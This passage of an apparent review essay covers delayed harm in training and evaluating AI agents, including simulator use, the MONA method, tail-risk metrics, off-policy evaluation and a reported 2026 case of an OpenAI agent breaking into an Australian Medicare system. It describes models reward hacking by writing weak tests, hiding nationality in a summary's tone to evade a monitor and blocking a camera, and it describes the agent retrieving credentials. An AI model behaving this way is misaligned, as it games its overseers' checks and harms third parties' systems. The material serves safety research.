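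In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) offered simulators to nine models that process images and text, and found a similar weakness. One set of tasks involved navigation, moving objects with a robot arm, and two grid puzzles. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so an agent could try any action safely and see its true result. The table shows averages over these tasks for five of the nine models.

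| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without the simulator | Success with the simulator available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Of the nine models, six did worse with the simulator available, two did slightly better and one did not change. In a second set of tasks, the models answered questions about images and could ask a video generator to show what would happen. GPT-5 never used the generator, and only the two Llama models used it in more than 10% of cases. Access to it made almost no difference to accuracy.

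Requiring agents to use the simulator reduced average success on all four tasks in the first set. Agents that called it repeatedly also tended to do worse, often because they kept replanning instead of acting. Qian and colleagues found that many agents used the simulator to confirm a single guess, and a badly chosen simulation could strengthen a mistaken belief. They recommend simulating several alternatives and comparing the results.

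These findings are evidence against simply giving an agent a simulator and expecting it to avoid late harm. They are weaker evidence against the method of Sun and colleagues, which decides when to forecast and turns the forecasts into written feedback, but the robbery example shows that the last step can still fail. The tasks also measured success at puzzles and navigation instead of harm, and GPT-5 was the newest model tested, so later models may do better. Another option is to train a model specifically to forecast. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a safety classifier recognised delayed harm better when it first forecast how an agent's task would continue.

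### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Hindsight and forecasting both aim to give training better information about later events. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about what an agent learns when later events determine its reward. Over several steps, it may find a plan that scores well for reasons its designers never intended, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the gap in monitoring. *MONA* calls this multi-step reward hacking and aims to prevent it even when the overseer, the person or system that assesses the agent, cannot detect it.

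Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the expected sum of later rewards to an action's immediate reward, r(s, a). Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) replaces that sum, so the agent maximises

r(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_A is the approval reward, the overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action actually leads to. Training then optimises each step separately, so a reward at a later step never changes how the agent values an earlier action.

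This looks like setting the discount factor to zero, but it does not have to ignore late harm. In the filter example, suppose a leak counts as a loss of 20 units of reward, and changing the filter scores 0:

| Training method | Value of skipping the change | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate reward only | 1 | skip |
| Ordinary training, discount factor 0.99 | 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 | skip |
| MONA, overseer knows that skipping causes leaks | 1 − 20 = −19 | change |
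| MONA, overseer does not know | 1 | skip |

The training horizon is one step, but the overseer can look 300 steps ahead and need not discount the leak. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected value of the next state under an optimal policy, MONA also finds an optimal policy. If it equals the expected value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In practice, nobody can give the overseer these values for a complicated task.

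The last row shows MONA's main weakness in handling delayed harm. An ordinary agent that trains on long enough episodes and does not discount costs can learn from leaks that nobody predicted. Under MONA, a leak at step 300 cannot correct the score for the skip at step 0, so if the overseer does not know the skip is dangerous, the agent will not learn that it is, no matter how many filters fail.

### What the MONA experiments found

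Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards:

- In a programming task, a language model first writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. The overseer checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover the whole problem.
- In a loan task, the model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides using only the summary. The artificial data make nationality a perfect guide to the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow is right only 70% of the time.
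- In a grid world, an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees the block go in, but the agent can obstruct the camera with one block and then score twice.

With ordinary training, the programming model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

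In the loan task, ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For one teacher who earned slightly more than she spent, the summary was reassuring when she was Welsh and doubtful when she was English. The model almost never triggered the monitor that penalised mentions of nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality, the accuracy of the model's decisions fell sharply. The accuracy of the MONA model's decisions did not, and that model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

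Farquhar and colleagues varied both the training horizon and the quality of the approval in the grid world. Agents with a long horizon learned to obstruct the camera, while the one-step agent did not. When they added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for good performance and short enough to prevent cheating.

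These experiments show that far-sighted approval can work, but they do not test harm that appears after a long delay. The two language-model tasks have only two steps each. The approval also covered known problems (incorrect tests and mentions of nationality), so the overseer did not have to predict something like a leak.

MONA trades some performance for safety, because an agent trained with it won't learn a good plan if the overseer cannot see why the first step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that defeated a champion at the board game Go with a move that experts first took for a mistake. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have found that move. In early 2025, they considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They thought MONA might become necessary for agents whose plans people could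 no longer evaluate.

MONA also does not stop the agent from cheating within a single step. For instance, the agent could persuade the overseer that a harmful action is useful, because the approval for that action is still part of its reward. Liang and colleagues found the same problem with immediate ratings.

### Should the rater see the outcome?

The two groups draw opposite conclusions about showing outcomes to the rater. Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in the loan task by changing the approval calculation. After the agent wrote its summary, a fixed copy of a decision model finished the task, and the score for that decision became the approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the fixed model responded to the signal. Short-sighted training no longer prevented the cheating, because the approval now rewarded it.

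They rank the possible sources of approval, from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. A more powerful predictor does this, such as a prediction market, where people bet on the result.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and sees the result.
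5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

RLHS is closest to the fourth, since a simulated user acts on the advice and the rater sees what happens. Farquhar and colleagues respond to RLHS by arguing that hindsight addresses misleading answers within a single step but can encourage cheating over several steps. For future systems, they think it would be safer to keep relying on the rater's foresight and improve it by other means.

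The experiments' results differ partly because the experiments contain different mistakes. In the shop, the outcome measures what the shopper wants, but the rater's expectations are wrong. In the loan task, the rule against using nationality is right, but the outcome score is wrong because it rewards decisions based on nationality. Seeing the outcome therefore corrects the rater's expectations in the shop but reinforces the scoring mistake in the loan task. The argument that a chatbot cannot influence the simulator is also limited, because the chatbot's advice must affect what the simulated user does to be useful, and an agent can use that influence to reach outcomes that score well for the wrong reasons.

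For the chemical plant, hindsight is more useful if leaks are easy to measure but hard to foresee, while approval is more useful if the agent could cause leaks to be underreported, for example by discouraging operators from reporting them. An overseer could also study leak records from other plants before scoring any actions. The approval would then reflect real delayed harm, and the agent could not raise its score by manipulating the records of the plant it controls.

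## Measuring long-run harm from short records

Leak records from other plants help an overseer only if they cover enough time after each skipped filter change. Testing a finished policy poses the same problem. A test covers a fixed number of steps and a limited number of runs, and sometimes the only data come from a different policy. Each of these limits can hide a late harm, even one that the training method handled correctly.

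### What the benchmarks test

Safety-Gymnasium, an enlarged successor to the Safety Gym tasks of Ray and colleagues, is a common test for constrained algorithms. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses tasks in which an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25. In the locomotion tasks, the cost at each step is 1 whenever the robot exceeds a speed limit. In the navigation tasks, it is the number of safety violations at that step, so a robot that leaves a hazard at step 200 incurs no further cost from it.

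*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), which uses the video game Doom, has longer episodes of 2,100 steps, or one minute of play at 35 steps per second. In most of its six tasks, the cost follows its cause almost at once.

| Task | Source of cost | Time between action and cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remedy Rush | Picking up poison | None |
| Armament Burden | Carrying too many weapons | None |
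| Volcanic Venture | Standing on lava | A jump |
| Precipice Plunge | Landing after a long fall | The fall |
| Collateral Damage | Hitting a neutral character with a rocket | The rocket's flight |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Injuring someone with an exploding barrel | None, or a short chain of explosions |

The hardest level of Armament Burden comes closest to having a delayed cost. A heavy load slows the agent and can stop it from jumping over acid pits, so picking up a weapon may lead to a costly fall later in the minute.

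An algorithm that ignored everything more than 300 steps ahead could probably do well on both benchmarks, so a good score is weak evidence that an algorithm handles delayed harm. To make the benchmarks more informative, the evaluator could withhold each cost from the agent for 300 steps while separately recording violations as they happen. The agent would then see the same costs as if the harm itself were delayed. With γ_c at 0.99, each violation would count as only 0.05 when the robot committed it, and a method that handles delay badly should commit many more violations.

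### Rare, severe runs

An average can also hide harm that is concentrated in a few runs. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures this concentration. At level α, it is the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1

Here q(u) is the cost that a share u of the runs do not exceed. Tetteh and Fleming set α to 0.1 and test each policy on 100 episodes, so their estimate is the average of the ten highest episode costs. In their example, a policy has no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within the budget of 25, but its CVaR is 100. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR is within the budget.

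In the filter example, a policy that skips the change in 5% of runs just meets the budget of 1. Half of the runs in its worst tenth have a leak, so its CVaR is 10. To lower the CVaR to 1, the agent would have to skip the change in at most 0.5% of runs.

Tetteh and Fleming first tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, in nine combinations of algorithm and task. None was tail-safe, and the CVaR ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. However, eight of the nine also exceeded the budget on average, so they would have failed the ordinary measure too. The exception was CPO on the PointGoal1 task, which the table shows alongside some of their other results.

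| Task | Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR (worst 10%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 (navigation) | TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 (navigation) | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |
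| Hopper (locomotion) | OQ-SAC | 2,877 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

OQ-SAC, the paper's own variant of SAC, explores optimistically and penalises an action according to the worst quarter of its predicted future costs. On PointPush1, its CVaR was about ten times its mean cost. Costs are never negative, so ten is the highest ratio possible (the table's figures give slightly more only because the mean is rounded). Almost all of the harm on that task therefore came from the worst tenth of episodes.

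Tetteh and Fleming also tried to control the tail on PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with four stricter kinds of constraint, in 38 training runs: the remaining-budget state of Sootla and colleagues, a learned estimate of which states are still safe, a multiplier that responds to the worst recent episodes, and a critic that predicts the whole distribution of future cost. On PointGoal1, stronger penalties drove the return towards zero, meaning the robot made little progress on the task, but its worst episodes were still bad, with a CVaR above about 130. They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, but they did not isolate the cause.

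The locomotion tasks were much easier. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. Simpler methods also succeeded, including an ordinary Lagrange multiplier with a lower internal budget, though that version had only one training run per task. The difference seems to be how often a policy can be both safe and useful in the same episode. With OQ-SAC, every HalfCheetah episode stayed within the budget and the typical return was high. On PointButton1, at most 7% of episodes were both safe and high-return.

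This explanation is plausible, but the tail was controllable in every locomotion task and in no navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. Varying the number of hazards on PointGoal1 tested for an effect within one kind of task. No setting was tail-safe. The CVaR was 41 with one hazard, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen, but it did not rise steadily, and each figure comes from a single training run.

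In the navigation episodes with the highest total cost, the agent repeatedly came into contact with hazards over much of the run. The results therefore may not apply to a plant where one late explosion causes all the damage.

CVaR can fail to distinguish a rare catastrophe from a milder, more frequent harm. If a harm happens in fewer than 10% of runs and nothing else has a cost, CVaR at the 0.1 level is ten times the mean cost. It is therefore 10 both for a leak with a cost of 20 in 5% of runs and for an explosion with a cost of 1,000 in 0.1% of runs. CVaR at the 0.001 level separates them (20 against 1,000) but requires far more data. An event with a 0.1% chance per run fails to appear in 100 test runs about 90% of the time, and an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

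### When the follow-up is too short

More runs do not help if they all end before the harm occurs. Suppose the delay between a skipped change and any resulting leak is exponentially distributed with a mean of 500 steps. An evaluator who stops looking 200 steps after each skip sees 1 − e^(−200/500), or about 33%, of the leaks.

| Mean delay (steps) | Seen within 200 steps | Seen within 1,000 steps | Seen within 2,000 steps |
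| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 86% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 500 | 33% | 86% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 39% | 63% |

A test of 1,000 steps detects fewer leaks than the middle column suggests, because a skip near the end leaves little time for a leak to appear. If the skips are spread evenly over the test and the mean delay is 500 steps, the evaluator sees only 57% of the leaks they eventually cause. The same cut-off removes late costs from training data, but in the test it makes the finished policy look safer than it is.

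An evaluator who knows the delay distribution can correct for the missing leaks by reweighting. If 33% of leaks appear within the follow-up, each observed leak counts as three. But the evaluator can learn very little about the distribution from the follow-up itself. Suppose 100 leaks appear within 200 steps. If the mean delay is 500 steps, those leaks arrive after 93 steps on average, and if it is 2,000, they arrive after 98. With 100 leaks, the standard error of that average is about 6 steps, so the evaluator can't tell the two cases apart. Yet a mean delay of 500 implies about 300 leaks in total, while a mean of 2,000 implies about 1,050.

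To tell them apart, the evaluator has to observe some long delays, which older actions can provide. If some skips happened 2,000 steps ago, their records show how leaks are spread over that period, and the evaluator can apply the same pattern to recent skips. This assumes that old and new skips lead to leaks in the same way, which may be false if the plant has changed its filters or the new agent skips changes in riskier conditions. It also assumes that early leaks are as severe as late ones. And if every leak takes exactly 300 steps, a 200-step follow-up contains none, so the estimate is zero whatever weight is applied.

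### Estimating one policy from another's records

Sometimes nobody can test the new policy at all, because a trial would be dangerous or take years. Off-policy evaluation uses records from an existing behaviour policy π₀ to estimate what a different target policy π would do. The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the records that the target policy would be more likely to produce. The weight of a record is a product over its steps:

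weight = Π π(aₜ|sₜ) / π₀(aₜ|sₜ)

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the target policy chooses the first 55% of the time. The ratio is 1.1 for the first action and 0.9 for the second. A 100-step record that contains only the first action has a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, while one that contains only the second has a weight of about 0.00003.

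Records that extreme almost never occur, but the spread of the weights still grows exponentially with the number of steps. In this example, 100 weighted records of 100 steps are about as informative as 37 records from the target policy. With 1,000 steps, it takes about 21,000 weighted records to match one record from the target policy. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, note that cutting the records short reduces this variance but introduces a bias that is hard to control. It may also remove a delayed harm from the records.

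A common refinement weights each step's cost only by the ratios up to that step. This improves the estimate of early costs, but late costs still have the most variable weights.

Long delays are less of a problem if decisions are rare, because the weight changes only at steps where the two policies differ. In the filter example, with a change due every 100 steps, the period from a skipped change to the resulting leak includes only four maintenance decisions, so the weights stay moderate. A robot that chooses an action at every step makes 300 choices over the same period.

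Liu, Tang and colleagues avoid the long product by weighting single steps instead of whole records. Each recorded cost gets the weight

w(s) × π(a|s)/π₀(a|s), where w(s) = d_π(s)/d_π₀(s)

Here d_π(s) is the long-run share of time (or a discounted version of it) that the target policy spends in state s, and d_π₀(s) is the same for the behaviour policy. The paper illustrates the gain with a ring of states. One policy mostly moves clockwise, and the other moves anticlockwise with the same high probability. Long records from one policy are very unlikely under the other, but each policy divides its time equally among the states. So w is 1 everywhere, and each weight is a single ratio, however long the record.

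The evaluator cannot observe w directly, but w must satisfy a balance condition. For every state s′, the average of w(s) times the action ratio, taken over the recorded steps that led to s′, must equal w(s′). The algorithm searches for a w that meets this condition, using a second function to find combinations of states where it fails.

The proof for the long-run average case assumes that the target policy has a unique long-run distribution over states, which excludes some kinds of permanent damage. It also assumes that the behaviour policy visits every state, so records from a plant that never skips a filter change can't show what would happen if it did. The method requires the probabilities with which both policies choose their actions, and a state that contains everything relevant to the future.

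That last requirement matters most for delayed harm. Suppose the behaviour policy skips 10% of filter changes, the target policy would skip 50%, and every skip leads to a leak 300 steps later. The recorded cost is 20 × 0.1/100 = 0.02 per step, but the target policy's true cost is 20 × 0.5/100 = 0.1 per step.

| State available to the evaluator | Weight of a recorded leak, on average | Estimated cost per step |
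| --- | --- | --- |
| Includes pending leaks | 5 | 0.1 |
| Time until the next filter change only | 1 | 0.02 |

If the state includes pending leaks, the evaluator can work out that leaks would be five times as common under the reckless policy. If it doesn't, the two policies appear to spend the same share of time in each state, so w is 1. The remaining ratio depends on what the agent does at the moment of the leak, which is unrelated to the leak's cause, so it averages 1. The evaluator would then conclude that the reckless policy causes no more leaks than the careful one. A product of ratios over the whole record would give the right answer on average, because it includes the decision to skip.

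### Short-term stand-ins for long-run harm

If a new policy has run for only a short time, an evaluator can try to predict its long-run harm from early signs. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes into one such prediction:

1. In older data with a long follow-up, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term ones.
2. Run the new policy and an alternative for a short time, and record the short-term outcomes of each.
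3. Use the model to predict the long-term outcome in both groups. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

The main test used a job-training experiment in California. Employment records from the first year and a half were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data. This was a favourable case because early employment is part of the nine-year outcome. If a leak takes 300 steps to develop, the early record includes none of the harm it causes.

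Predictions of long-run harm depend heavily on which short-term outcomes the model includes. In the reminder app example, the midday message raises total responses in the first month and lowers them only later. But by day 28, the evening response rate would already have fallen to about 26% with the midday message, compared with 45% without it. A model that included this rate could predict the later loss.

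The method works only if the policy affects the long-term outcome entirely through the short-term outcomes in the model. Suppose the model uses pipe vibration to predict leaks. In the older data, 30% of plants with strong vibration later leaked, compared with 5% of the rest. A new agent raises the share of plants with strong vibration from 10% to 20%, so the predicted chance of a leak rises from 7.5% to 10%, which adds 0.5 to the expected cost. But the agent also uses a cleaning fluid that slowly weakens the seals without causing vibration, which adds another 10 percentage points to the chance of a leak. The surrogate index therefore misses four-fifths of the true increase in expected cost, which is 2.5.

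Training an agent on the index would make this worse. The agent could reduce the vibration by clamping the pipes more tightly, which would lower the predicted harm and leave the leaks unchanged. This problem wouldn't show up in the older data, because nobody in those plants had a reason to hide the vibration.

### A breach that took 84 days to report

An evaluation can also miss harm that has already happened. In June 2026, OpenAI gave an experimental agent a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the agency Services Australia. According to a later company statement reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the system. The company found no evidence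 that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its own response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a detailed timeline, based on emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
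| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the Medicare system | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 89 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, a day before the first internal record in the timeline, but the order of events is not in dispute. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company had learnt that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

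The breach was a late-observed cost rather than a delayed one. The unauthorised access happened on 18 June, but a safety report on the agent written in July would have recorded no harm from it. The government's systems had not issued an alert either, and Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that an official investigation would examine why.

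Reweighting could not have corrected the July count, because there was no stable pattern of delays from which to estimate the number of undiscovered incidents. OpenAI found the breach when it reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs, which it did because its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. Without that attack, the breach might have stayed hidden for much longer.

The recorded severity changed as well. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but the later statement listed credentials among the items retrieved. The count for earlier months may also rise, because The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

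### What a report of long-run cost should state

A claim that a policy is safe in the long run is hard to check unless the report gives the horizon, the undiscounted cost, the timing of the costs, the tail of the cost distribution and the follow-up period. The horizon should be in real time as well as steps, because HASARD's 2,100 steps last only a minute. The undiscounted cost matters even if the algorithm trained on a discounted one. Tetteh and Fleming handle this well. They train their own method with a discount factor of 0.99 but evaluate every policy on undiscounted totals, and they plot how cost accumulates during an episode, which shows whether a policy is postponing harm.

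For the tail, the report should give the level α, the number of runs and the cost of the worst run. The follow-up entry should record how long after each action someone kept looking for harm, how they looked, and the date they stopped. For the agent that entered the Medicare system, an honest entry at the end of July would have been "no known breaches after 43 days, with no review of past runs", a much weaker claim than "no breaches".

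Here is how such a report might look for a plant agent that skips every filter change, with one change due every 100 steps and a leak 300 steps after each skip:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Horizon | 1,000 steps per run, at one hour per step (about six weeks) |
| Undiscounted cost | 140 per run (1.5 with γ_c at 0.99) |
| Timing | Nothing before step 300, then 20 every 100 steps |
| Tail | CVaR of 140 at the 0.1 level over 100 runs; the worst run also cost 140 |
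| Follow-up | None after the run ends; the last three skips had 300 steps or less |

A reader who saw only the discounted figure would think the policy was slightly over its budget of 1. The timing and follow-up entries also let the reader work out that three more leaks, with a total cost of 60, are due after the run ends.
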